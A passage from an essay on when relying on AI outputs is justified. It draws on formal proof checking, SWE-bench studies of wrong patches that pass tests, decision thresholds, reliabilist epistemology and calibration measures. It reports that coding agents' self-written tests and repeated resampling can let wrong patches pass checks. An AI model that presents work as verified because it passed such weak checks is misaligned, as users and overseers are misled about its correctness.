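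However, the check covers only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI's model both found the argument and wrote the formal version, so a mistranslation could pass the checker. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on unsolved problems, deals with this by itself writing the Lean statement of each conjecture. The model then has to prove either that statement or its negation.

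Without a formal check, the reader must again depend on experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of these attempts is hard to establish without expert review.

#### Real test suites

Ordinary software tests are weaker than Lean, and often weaker than the 1% in the example. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems on which researchers score AI systems by running tests on their patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports an earlier study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. The corresponding share in the invented example is just under 4%. (The 1% there is a share of the wrong patches, and the 7.8% is a share of the passing ones, so the two figures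 aren't comparable.)

Patches that pass can be wrong much more often when the tests are known to be poor. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 problems with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed part of SWE-bench. Additional tests showed that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those problems (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong, again counting only problems with insufficient tests.

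Stronger test suites let fewer wrong patches through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used problems from programming contests, whose organisers write tests to catch wrong solutions. Of 216 patches that passed and differed from the reference answer, only 4 were wrong. Three of those four were heavy rewrites, so a programmer has some reason to check a patch more carefully when it changes more than the bug seems to require.

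The mistakes that get through are often serious. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. In 47%, the logic was fundamentally wrong, and another 35% fixed the main case but missed edge cases. The stronger tests also rejected some valid fixes, with an estimated false-negative rate of 10.6%. Rejecting good patches wastes work but barely lowers the share of passing patches that are right. If the suite in the example rejected one right patch in ten, about 96% of passing patches would still be right.

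The 1% can also change with the system being tested. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass a fixed check more often, so a test suite that worked well with last year's assistant may let through a larger share of this year's mistakes. Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps, also write their own tests. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, point out that these suites can accept wrong patches or reject right ones even when they meet a natural standard, failing on the broken program and passing once the correct patch is in place. They built a benchmark of 82,579 candidate patches to test for both faults.

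Trying again until something passes doesn't solve the problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that an imperfect check limits the accuracy of this strategy, however much computing power it uses. Suppose the assistant can't fix a bug, so all its patches are wrong. If each patch has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass in 100 attempts. A programmer who sees only that patch, and not the failures before it, would be badly wrong to give it a 96% chance of being right.

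### Reliance as a decision

Both counterexamples so far concern belief, but reliance also includes acting on an output without believing it. Whether this is reasonable depends on what is at stake as well as the chance that the output is right.

Suppose she can either check a fix or apply it unchecked. Take checking as the baseline. An unchecked fix that is right gains *b*, perhaps the time she would have spent checking, and one that is wrong costs *c*. If the fix has a probability *p* of being right, applying it unchecked has an expected gain of

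*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive when *p*(*b* + *c*) is greater than *c*, which gives the decision threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong fix does three times as much harm as a right one does good, then *c* = 3*b* and the threshold is 75%. The assistant's 90% reliability on common bugs is above that and its 40% on rare bugs is well below it, so it matters whether she can tell which kind of bug she has.

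Low reliability can be enough when errors do little harm. Suppose the assistant suggests which file to search first, and a right suggestion saves the programmer ten minutes while a wrong one wastes one. The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so an assistant that is right only 20% of the time is worth following and saves her 1.2 minutes per suggestion on average. No reliabilist would call this process reliable, since most of its answers are false, and she would not be justified in believing any one of them. But she is justified in relying on it in the broad sense that includes acting. The first step of the argument is therefore false as a requirement on action, unless "reliable" means "reliable enough for this purpose".

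High reliability can be insufficient when errors do serious harm. About 96% of the patches that pass the test suite are correct, or about 25 for every wrong one. Accepting them without further checks is worthwhile only if a wrong patch does less than 25 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A mistake in an infusion pump's software could easily do more harm than that. If a wrong patch does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for accepting patches unchecked is 99%, and she should check every one.

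Stroebl and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiments. When they counted the harm done by wrong solutions that passed, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten. Beyond that, the harm from the extra wrong solutions outweighed the benefit of the extra right ones.

The formula assumes that checking is possible and gives the right answer. In an emergency there may be no time to check, and the alternative may be to do nothing, which changes both *b* and *c*. The formula also requires a common scale for gains and losses. A programmer searching through files can measure both in minutes, but minutes can't measure harm to a patient, who gains nothing from the time saved.

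### Do the stakes affect what is justified?

Schmidt and Blatt think that moral stakes help determine how reliable a process must be to justify a belief. They start from a gap in computational reliabilism, which, like Goldman's theory, doesn't say how high the rate of true beliefs must be.

They use a well-known pair of examples about a bank to show what could fill the gap. You plan to deposit a cheque on Friday afternoon, see a long queue and remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. You go home, and the bank does open the next day. Missing the deposit would mean a small fine in the first version and disaster in the second. Many people are inclined to say that you knew the bank would be open in the first version but not in the second, where you ought to have checked the opening hours. Your memory is equally good in both, so the difference seems to come from the stakes. Philosophers call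 this effect *pragmatic encroachment*.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that if pragmatic encroachment is real, a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. For their robot that searches buildings for radiation, the rate must be very high, because a false belief could put the public and the emergency services in extreme danger. They add that an overall rate may not be enough, since false alarms and missed dangers may need separate limits, as may errors that affect different social groups. The people who assess the system must also consider what its errors would mean in that setting, and give a more thorough justification when more is at stake.

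The opposing view, *epistemic purism*, is that stakes affect what a person should do but not whether her belief is justified. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge this view but don't try to refute it, and their conclusion assumes some form of encroachment. A purist can explain the bank cases with the decision threshold. In both versions, your evidence gives the same probability that the bank will be open, but the possible disaster in the second raises *c* and with it the probability you need before going home without checking. On this view, you should check in the second version because a mistake would be worse, although your belief is as well supported as in the first.

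Purism also fits the reliabilist idea that justification depends on a tendency towards truth, since worse consequences don't make an error more likely. Suppose the programmer diagnoses a bug in code that she uses in both a throwaway script and an infusion pump. The purist says that she has one belief, with one degree of support, and two decisions to make. A defender of encroachment has to say that the belief is justified for the script and unjustified for the pump, or explain why one of the two uses determines whether it is justified.

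But purism has an awkward consequence of its own. On this view, the programmer could truthfully say, "I know the bug is in line 47, but I'd better not act on that until I've checked." This sounds odd, because knowing something usually seems to be enough for acting on it. The purist has to explain why it sounds odd, perhaps by saying that the remark is true but misleading. Defenders of encroachment can explain it more simply by saying that, with a patient's safety at stake, she doesn't yet know where the bug is.

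For the pump, both sides tell her to check before she changes the code. They disagree about what she may believe in the meantime, and about whether she can tell a colleague working on the script that she knows where the bug is.

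## Is reliability sufficient?

Under Goldman's opening principle, a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. The best-known counterexamples describe people who have a reliable faculty but no reason to think they have one.

### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour published the most famous example in 1980. Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. He has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having this power. One day, a hunch leads him to believe that the US president is in New York. BonJour holds that this belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it.

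Beddor sets out BonJour's argument. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, that belief is irrational because he has no reason for it, and so is his belief about where the president is, which rests partly on it. If he doesn't think he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he should treat his belief as an unfounded hunch and give it up.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 example replaces the mysterious power with a machine. During routine brain surgery, a doctor secretly implants a "Tempucomp" in a patient, an accurate thermometer connected to a device that turns its readings into thoughts. The patient, Truetemp, later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He believes it and never checks. Most people can't judge the temperature that precisely, and Truetemp has no reason to think he is different.

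Like Truetemp, an AI user may get true beliefs from a machine whose record they don't know. Suppose a programmer installs a new editor and finds a coding assistant already in it. She doesn't know who made it or how well it performs, but she believes its diagnosis of a common bug. The assistant diagnoses 90% of such bugs correctly. Her belief is justified according to Goldman's opening principle, but not according to BonJour's reasoning.

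The comparison isn't exact. The programmer knows that companies sell coding assistants and that other programmers find them useful, which is weak evidence that this one does better than guessing. Norman has no such evidence. Truetemp doesn't know that his thoughts come from a device, whereas the programmer can see where the diagnosis came from and decide whether to accept it.

A closer parallel is Vogel's example of Roxanne, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roxanne is a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no prior reason to think so. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such observations she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Perception, deduction and induction are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, even though she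 has never checked the gauge against anything else.

A programmer could make the same mistake by believing every diagnosis her assistant gives and counting each one as a success. After 1,000 bugs, her tally would show a perfect record, whether the assistant had been right 800 times or 100. One proposed remedy is to disallow any investigation that could never count against the hypothesis. The problem affects reliabilism and every other theory on which people can get justified beliefs from a method without first having grounds to think it reliable. Theories that require such grounds seem to lead to widespread scepticism, since people would also need grounds to think their eyesight and memory reliable.

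### Adding a condition

Some reliabilists try to explain why Norman seems unjustified by looking at the people who judge him. *Approved-list reliabilism* holds that people keep mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, and judge a belief by which list includes the process that produced it, or a similar one. Clairvoyance resembles powers that most people distrust, so they judge Norman's belief to be unjustified even though his hunches are right in the story. The theory could also explain why two programmers with different experiences of AI disagree about whether a colleague should believe an assistant. But explaining how people make these judgements doesn't by itself show which programmer is correct.

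Jack Lyons adds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as human vision did. This condition excludes Truetemp's implant, and Norman's clairvoyance if he got it in a recent accident. Lyons supports it with the case of Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance and whose belief about his own president seems justified. Beddor responds with Nyrmoon's cousin, Noramoon, who was born without the ability but gained an even more reliable version when she was exposed to radioactive waste an hour after birth. Beddor is inclined to think that her belief is just as justified as Nyrmoon's, which suggests that the origin of a person's own faculty matters less than Lyons supposes.

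Juan Comesaña instead requires a belief to rest on evidence, and Norman's bare hunch doesn't rest on any. This hardly restricts the programmer, because she always has the answer on her screen as evidence. The harder question is whether that evidence supports her belief. Comesaña once thought that evidence supports a belief if it makes the belief objectively likely to be true, but cases like that of a trainee doctor changed his mind. The trainee sees a set of symptoms that only one disease can cause, but he hasn't studied them and has no idea what they mean. The symptoms don't seem to support his believing that the patient has the disease.

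A programmer who knows nothing about her assistant is in much the same position as the trainee. The assistant's diagnosis may be a good sign of what is wrong with her code, but she doesn't know that it is. Comesaña can say that the diagnosis gives her little support for believing it, because he no longer explains support by objective probability. Beddor objects that this abandons one of reliabilism's main aims, to explain justification without unexplained notions such as evidential support.

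### Defeaters

A *defeater* is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. In one of Beddor's examples, Dina sees a sculpture in a museum and believes that it is red. Steph, who works there, then tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. Steph is mistaken, but Dina is no longer justified in believing that the sculpture is red. Her eyesight is as reliable as before, so its reliability can't explain the change.

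Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. The programmer has one if a debugger shows that the loop on line 47 already reaches the last item. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think her grounds for the belief don't indicate the truth. She has one if she notices that she pasted an old version of the function into the assistant.

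Goldman anticipated the problem in 1979 and added a condition. Under this condition, a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available and using it as well would have led her to give up the belief. Dina could have believed Steph, who is usually right, so her belief is unjustified. Goldman had in mind processes such as recalling evidence people already have and working out what it implies. He did not mean that people must always look for new evidence.

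This condition deals with some cases of misplaced trust. Suppose the programmer's code has a timing error, and the assistant's last three diagnoses of timing errors were wrong. If remembering those failures would stop her from believing the new diagnosis, her belief is unjustified even if she doesn't think of them. But if she has never used the assistant on timing errors, her belief doesn't fail the condition just because she could have tested the assistant on old ones.

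In 1986, Goldman suggested that Norman has a defeater too. Norman should reason that he probably isn't clairvoyant, because if he were, he would have noticed some sign of it by now, such as inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. Beddor tests this explanation with Baby Norman, who is too young to have gathered evidence about whether he is clairvoyant. The baby believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen, and Beddor is inclined to say that this belief is justified.

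That comes close to accepting the result BonJour rejected. A reliabilist could go further and say that the adult Norman is also justified but can't show it. Goldman's theory already allows for justified beliefs that people can't defend. The drawback is that Norman would be justified in believing something that, as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing.

On her first day with an unfamiliar assistant, the programmer resembles Baby Norman in that she has had no chance to see it succeed or fail. But she has probably heard that language models make confident mistakes. That warning gives her a reason not to be certain, but it doesn't clearly defeat her belief, since an assistant can make mistakes and still get 90% of common bugs right.

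Goldman's condition also has counterexamples. Suppose the exhibition's curator, Cora, tells Dina that Steph has confused the sculpture with another one. Dina now seems justified again in believing that the sculpture is red. But believing Steph is still a reliable process, and it would have changed Dina's mind, so the condition wrongly makes her belief unjustified. The same problem arises for Harry, who sees a tree in good light. Harry is good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in his sceptical period in 1975, and he would suspend judgement about the tree if he made the prediction. The condition therefore makes his belief unjustified, even though he has no good reason to consult an imaginary sceptic.

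Beddor's own proposal explains defeaters in terms of reliability. The inputs to a person's reliable processes, such as what Dina sees and what Steph tells her, give that person reasons for belief, and some reasons defeat others. Cora's remark defeats the reason Steph gave Dina, so Dina can again rely on what she saw. Harry's prediction gives him no reason to think that there is no tree or that his eyes are deceiving him, so it defeats nothing. On this theory, reliability is still central to justification, but a reliable origin is not always enough, because a person's other reasons matter too.

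### Too much confidence in a reliable source

These theories mostly treat belief as all or nothing, but people are more sure of some beliefs than of others. Suppose the programmer believes all 1,000 of the assistant's diagnoses and is 99% sure of each. The assistant is right 80% of the time, which might be enough to justify her beliefs. But her confidence should lead her to expect about 10 mistakes, and she will get about 200.

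This overconfidence can be expensive. Suppose a wrong fix does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so that the decision threshold is 90%. Because she is 99% sure, she applies every fix without checking. If *b* is the benefit of a right fix, she expects an average gain of

0.99*b* − 0.01 × 9*b* = 0.9*b*

Her actual average result is

0.8*b* − 0.2 × 9*b* = −*b*

She expects each unchecked fix to help her nearly as much as a correct one would, but on average each one hurts her as much as a correct one would have helped.

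A reliabilist can reply that the programmer's beliefs are justified even though her confidence is not. Someone can be justified in believing that a train will arrive on time and still be wrong to feel certain of it. But confidence matters for reliance, because the programmer needs to know how sure to be before she can decide whether to check a fix. A reliable source doesn't make whatever confidence she has appropriate. Some reliabilists extend the theory to credences, or degrees of confidence, which they assess by their accuracy. The assistant's share of right answers then no longer settles whether the user's confidence is justified.

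The argument is weaker when mistakes do little harm. If she is working on a throwaway script with a threshold of 50%, she should apply the fix unchecked whether she is 80% or 99% sure. She is still overconfident, but that doesn't lead her to a bad decision.

### Rare but severe errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, raised a different objection in a 2020 talk, arguing that a count of right answers ignores how bad the wrong ones are. Suppose investigators use a face recognition program that has nearly always identified the right suspect, but then it identifies an innocent person. One mistake hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys holds that an error can be serious enough for people to stop regarding the program as reliable, however rare such errors are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) presents this argument and responds to it.

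Durán illustrates such errors with an Ariane 5 rocket that broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software tried to convert a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. But the failure can be explained without appealing to the error's severity. The new rocket flew differently, so the software's success on Ariane 4 was a poor guide to how it would perform on Ariane 5. The software's reliability on Buijsman's local measure would be the same even if the error had been harmless.

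Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. A random error is an unpredictable fault that is hard to reproduce, and Durán thinks a program can have one and still be reliable. To find out whether an error was random, people can run the program again under similar conditions. If the same severe error recurs, it is probably systematic. But this shows only that the error is repeatable, not that it is common. A program might misidentify the same innocent man every time and make no mistakes about anyone else. A reviewer of the article pointed out that running a system again isn't always possible or sensible, as the rocket shows, and Durán agrees that such cases need different treatment.

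When an error is systematic, Durán looks for a fault in people's grounds for thinking the program reliable:

- The grounds may apply only in certain conditions. A program that works on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. People should then suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
- The grounds may be mistaken. The developers of a program that classified people as criminals from their faces reported about 95% accuracy, but the program had no connection to any theory of what causes crime. People should abandon such grounds once better ones are available.
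- The grounds may leave something out. A program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán wants doctors and other experts to examine critical outputs like this one, and to revise their view of the program if necessary.

Durán also suspects that Humphreys demands more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. An AI system identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for covid-19. The drug relieved symptoms but also made patients more susceptible to other viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán thinks the system remained reliable for other patients. But he accepts that severe errors are a problem for reliabilism and that his conditions probably won't cover all of them.

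Humphreys is right that severe errors matter more than one would judge from their frequency alone, but an epistemic purist can treat the harm they cause as a reason to be cautious about acting on an output, not a reason to doubt it. Even if the face recognition program were right 9,999 times out of 10,000, a court could refuse to convict on its output alone while accepting that it is very probably right.

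A single error can also cast doubt on a system's other answers if it reveals how the system works. Durán describes an image classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. If the classifier calls a husky in the snow a wolf, a user who works out why has an undercutting defeater for its other answers, including the correct ones. The nature of the error matters more here than its frequency, as Humphreys claims, but the error needn't do any harm.

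### From justified belief to justified action

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept the reliabilist view that people can be justified in believing a reliable system that nobody can explain. They therefore think calls for explainable AI may be misplaced if the explanations are meant only to justify belief.

Smart and colleagues' objection concerns decisions that seriously affect other people. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending to help officials decide whether to release him. Even if the score is reliable, they argue, the decision also needs a moral justification. The prisoner must be able to contest it, and someone must be accountable for it. But he can't give the program new information or explain his circumstances, and its score reflects statistics about groups of prisoners, which don't explain why he in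 particular would reoffend. They recommend adding human procedures around such systems so that people can challenge the decisions.

A reliabilist can accept all of this, since reliabilism is a theory of justified belief and is compatible with a right of appeal. The objection works only against the further claim that a system's reliability is enough to justify acting on its output.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion about medicine. They hold that a doctor's justified belief in a reliable system's result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it.

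In one example, an algorithm detects an increased risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a potentially life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent it. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups believe the algorithm and want to put safety first.

Suppose doctors agree that a baby's risk of infection is 20% but disagree about how to weigh the harms. Those who think that failing to prevent an infection is nine times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics have a treatment threshold of 10%, so they treat the baby. Those who think it is only twice as bad have a threshold of about 33%, so they wait. A more reliable algorithm might change the 20% estimate, but the doctors would still have to decide how to compare the two harms.

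Patients also have their own values. A system that ranks treatments by how much they prolong life might rank them correctly and still be a poor guide for someone who cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the options with patients rather than simply follow the system's recommendation.

These arguments show that reliability is not sufficient for warranted reliance when reliance includes acting, but they don't show that calibration is the missing condition. Even if the risk score were perfectly calibrated, the prisoner would still be unable to appeal. Even if the sepsis prediction were perfectly calibrated, doctors would still have to decide how to weigh an infection against side effects. Calibration matters in the sepsis case because doctors compare the predicted risk with a threshold for treatment. If only 5% of babies with a predicted risk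 of 20% develop sepsis, the doctors with a 10% threshold will treat babies whom, by their own standards, they should not treat.

### If the process includes the user

The argument from confidence faces a strong objection. If Schmidt and Blatt are right that the process includes the user, a user who trusts the assistant too much makes the process less reliable, because she believes answers she should have rejected. The reliability of the whole process then already depends on how well she judges the assistant, which is why recognising every rare bug raised a programmer's share of true beliefs from 80% to 90%. On this view, calibration is part of reliability, and the four-step argument adds no further condition.

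This objection succeeds when misplaced confidence affects which answers a person believes, but misplaced confidence doesn't always have that effect. Suppose Ana and Beth both recognise every rare bug and believe only the assistant's 800 diagnoses of common ones. Ana is 90% sure of each diagnosis and Beth is 99% sure. Both have 720 true beliefs and 80 false ones, so their processes are equally reliable, but Beth expects only 8 mistakes. If they apply a fix unchecked only when they are at least 95% sure of the diagnosis, Ana will check all 800 fixes and Beth will apply them all, including the 80 wrong ones.

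Even a perfectly reliable process can leave someone with the wrong level of confidence. Suppose Carla accepts diagnoses only for one very familiar kind of bug. She accepts 100 of them, and all are right, but she is only 80% sure of each, so she expects 20 mistakes. If she checks every diagnosis she is less than 90% sure of, she will check all 100 unnecessarily.

The reliabilist could reply that, for each bug, Beth believes both that the diagnosis is right and that it has a 99% chance of being right. For common bugs the chance is 90%, so her belief about the chance is false every time, and the process that produces it is unreliable. This makes calibration a kind of reliability, but the share of correct diagnoses doesn't measure it, because it concerns beliefs about chances. Carla's case shows that those beliefs can be false even when every diagnosis is right.

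Whether calibration is a further condition depends on what reliability includes. If reliability is the share of a person's believed diagnoses that are true, calibration is a separate requirement. If reliability also covers her beliefs about how likely each diagnosis is to be true, calibration is part of it, but reliabilism then loses some of its practical appeal. To show that a programmer's process was reliable, someone would have to record how sure she was of each diagnosis, as well as count how many of a thousand solved bugs the assistant diagnosed correctly.

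## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Goldman's formula counts true beliefs, but credences can't be counted this way. Suppose the programmer has a credence of 0.8 that the bug is in line 47. Her credence is neither true nor false, wherever the bug turns out to be, and she may have been right to be 80% sure even if it's somewhere else. A reliabilist who wants to say when credences are justified needs another measure of how reliable the process behind them is.

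One way to measure reliability is to count how often a process gives credence to propositions that turn out to be true. *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (Tang 2016) shows that this is too lenient. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in a city. Each day for a month, someone who knows this has a credence of only 0.51 that it will rain. By chance, it rains every day that month. All of the credences were in true propositions, but the person should have been much surer of rain.

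### Closeness to the truth

Another option is to measure how close a credence is to the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The simplest measure is the distance between the two, but Dunn (2015) objects in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* that it favours extreme credences. A programmer who is 70% sure of a diagnosis expects an average distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she made herself certain instead, she would expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. She would therefore expect a better score from being more confident than her evidence supports.

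The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, removes this incentive by squaring the distance. Lower scores are better, and the programmer now expects a score of 0.21 if she stays at 70% and 0.30 if she moves to certainty. A measure is called *strictly proper* if people always expect to score best by reporting the credence they actually have.

Dunn argues that even the Brier score doesn't measure reliability. In his example, a blue patch in a tree is a blue jay 95% of the time, but a red patch is a cardinal only 70% of the time, because some red patches are berries. A birdwatcher who is 70% sure of a cardinal whenever she sees red is responding as well as she can, and her average score is 0.21. Another who is only 60% sure of a blue jay whenever he sees blue is far too cautious, yet he gets a better score of 0.17. His score is better only because blue jays are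 easier to identify.

### Ramsey's habits and Dunn's measure

Dunn's alternative comes from Frank Ramsey, who wrote about reasonable degrees of belief in 1926. *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang, 2025) explains his example of a person who sees a yellow toadstool and must decide how sure to be that it is unwholesome. Ramsey says that if the person is going to think the same way about every yellow toadstool, his degree of belief should generally equal the proportion of them that are unwholesome. Ramsey judged a habit of thought by how close its degrees of belief come to the proportion of cases in which it leads to the truth, and he judged a single opinion by the habit that produced it.

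His reason was practical. A credence that matches the actual frequency can still lead to a bad result on one occasion, as when someone sensibly leaves an umbrella at home and gets wet. But if someone overestimates how often the worse of two actions succeeds, and so keeps choosing it, they will almost certainly end up worse off over many choices.

Dunn turns Ramsey's idea into a measure. He groups propositions by the credence a process gives them, finds the share of each group that is true, and averages the squared gaps between credence and share, weighting each group by its size. The cardinal watcher scores a perfect 0, and the overcautious watcher scores (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225.

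A lucky record shouldn't count as reliability, so Dunn also includes credences the process would have produced in similar circumstances. He imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks him a question. The professor happens to have always told Jane the truth, but asking him is still an unreliable way to find things out.

Goldman raised a worry about calibration in 1986. If 70% of the propositions someone has opinions about are true, she could be perfectly calibrated by giving them all a credence of 0.7. Dunn replies that if the 70% is a coincidence, the match won't last as she forms new opinions. But sometimes the match is guaranteed. Anyone who has an opinion about every proposition and its negation can be calibrated by giving everything a credence of 0.5, since exactly half of those propositions must be true. Dunn accepts that this is perfectly reliable, but he compares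 it to seeing a tiger and believing only that there either is or isn't a tiger, which can't be wrong but is no help.

### Tang's grounds

Tang doesn't think calibration is enough for justification. His example is a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in a city and announces a 20% chance every morning without looking at the latest data. She is calibrated, but if strong signs of rain appear and she ignores them, her credence of 0.2 is no longer justified.

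He therefore evaluates a credence by its *grounds*, the experiences, memories and other mental states on which a person bases it. A credence of *x* in a proposition is justified if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The person bases it on a ground that gives the proposition an objective probability of about *x*.
2. The person has no more inclusive ground that gives the proposition a different probability.

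The second condition serves as a defeater. Suppose someone seems to see an elephant but ignores a memory of having taken a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. The experience and the memory together form a more inclusive ground, on which an elephant is unlikely. Similarly, a programmer might be 80% sure of a diagnosis because of the assistant's overall record, even though she can see that the bug is a rare one and her fuller grounds support only 40%.

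Tang defines a proposition's objective probability as how often propositions of its sort would be true in similar cases, including hypothetical ones. This brings back the generality problem. Suppose a student named Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and believes it with a credence of 0.9. The similar cases could be everything the teacher says, everything she says about Darwin, or everything any teacher says. Tang borrows William Alston's answer that which cases count as similar depends on which features of the situation Ida's own psychological mechanism responds to. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and points out that all reliabilists share it.

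In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, Comesaña disagrees about the kind of probability involved, arguing that it can only be *epistemic*, a matter of what the evidence supports. Tang avoids this reading because it may be circular. If the epistemic probability of rain is just the credence in rain that the evidence would justify, that probability can't explain what makes a credence justified.

### Why want justified credences?

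In *What is justified credence?* (2018), Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts count the same credences as justified once some details are repaired. Suppose the process is "giving this proposition a credence of *x* on this ground". It always produces the credence *x*, so it is calibrated exactly when the proposition is true in a share *x* of the cases where the person has that ground, which is also Tang's first condition.

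One repair concerns Tang's second condition. Two people are 50% sure that a fair die has landed on an even number, and both base this only on the fact that the die is fair. The first has been told two things, that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. The second has been told that it is 2 or 3. They have the same information, and it supports 50%. But the first person also has the intermediate ground that the number is below 4, which supports a credence of only a third, so Tang's condition makes her credence unjustified and the second person's justified. Pettigrew sees no difference between them. He replaces the condition with a distinction between a credence that fits the ground a person used and one that fits all the grounds she has.

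Pettigrew's main objection, the *Connection Problem*, is that neither Dunn's nor Tang's account explains why anyone should want justified credences. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who form any credence on the matter, and Dunn and Tang don't say what is good about matching the frequency of truth. Pettigrew adds that they can't simply call calibration valuable in itself, because giving 0.5 to everything achieves it too easily. And someone whose only opinions are a credence of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its negation is miscalibrated, although both credences are nearly ideal.

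The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* illustrates a similar objection with a coin that lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the others. A credence of 0.001 that the first toss lands heads is perfectly calibrated and a credence of 0.993 isn't, even though the first toss did land heads. Defenders of calibration can reply that the objection begs the question, since on their view credences should match frequencies, not the truth of single propositions.

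Pettigrew instead starts from the value of accuracy. A credence is justified, he proposes, if no other credence based on the same ground has a noticeably better expected accuracy. Under any continuous, strictly proper measure, the best credence equals the objective probability given the ground. Ana and Beth, for example, accept only diagnoses of common bugs, which are right 90% of the time. Ana's credence of 0.9 therefore has an expected Brier score of 0.09, the lowest possible, while Beth's credence of 0.99 has a score of about 0.098. This account justifies the same credences as before, but it also gives a reason to want them, since they have the highest expected accuracy the evidence allows.

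In *Accuracy Uncomposed*, Levinstein makes a related demand of Pettigrew himself, who had elsewhere required any legitimate measure of inaccuracy to take calibration into account. Levinstein argues that if calibration is valuable, a theory based on accuracy should explain its value rather than assume it.

Ramsey also answered the Connection Problem, but on the practical grounds that people whose credences match the frequencies make better decisions in the long run. For a programmer deciding which fixes to check, this is the answer that matters most, though it may not satisfy someone looking for a purely epistemic value.

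Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* recently returned to average accuracy, defining the reliability of a credence as its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations. Beddor suggests that the credences people start with, before they have any evidence, are reliable enough if they score as well as the person is able to on that topic. A standard like this would favour Dunn's cardinal watcher, who can't do better, over the overcautious one, who can. But Tang had already raised a difficulty for standards that depend on ability. Someone who can't follow a simple logical inference may be doing her best when she gives its conclusion a low credence, but that credence still doesn't seem perfectly justified.

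Beddor objects that the accounts of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew allow fully justified credences to break the rules of Bayesianism, the theory that credences should obey the laws of probability and change with evidence in a fixed way.

### The graining problem

Calibration depends on how finely one groups the cases. Dunn describes 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a broken finger. One diagnostic method uses only the swelling and gives every patient a 70% chance of a break. Another also uses pain, and gives a 50% chance to the 50 patients with little pain, of whom 25 have a break, and a 90% chance to the 50 with severe pain, of whom 45 do. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but they give the same patient different probabilities.

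In *What is justified credence?* (2017), a blog version of his paper, Pettigrew calls Dunn's reason for not equating justification with calibration the *Graining Problem*, and he thinks it can be answered. Dunn says that the two methods are equally reliable but that the second has the further virtue of giving more discriminating information. He thinks a doctor who has both available would be more justified in using the second, since it takes account of everything the first does and more. On Pettigrew's distinction, a doctor who ignores the pain and settles on 70% has a credence that fits the ground she used but not all the grounds she has.

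According to the encyclopedia entry, defenders of calibration treat the way propositions are grouped as part of a person's state of mind, along with her credences. They don't claim that there is one correct grouping. A finer grouping isn't always better, since with one patient in each group only complete certainty could be calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

For a system that states its confidence, calibration is the condition that, for every level of confidence *x* it uses,

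P(correct | confidence = *x*) = *x*

The vertical bar means "given that". The coding assistant meets the condition if it reports 80% confidence for all 1,000 bugs, but not if it reports 99%.

A system that states many different figures may use each one only a few times, so researchers usually sort its answers into bins, such as 80–90%. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by how many answers each bin contains:

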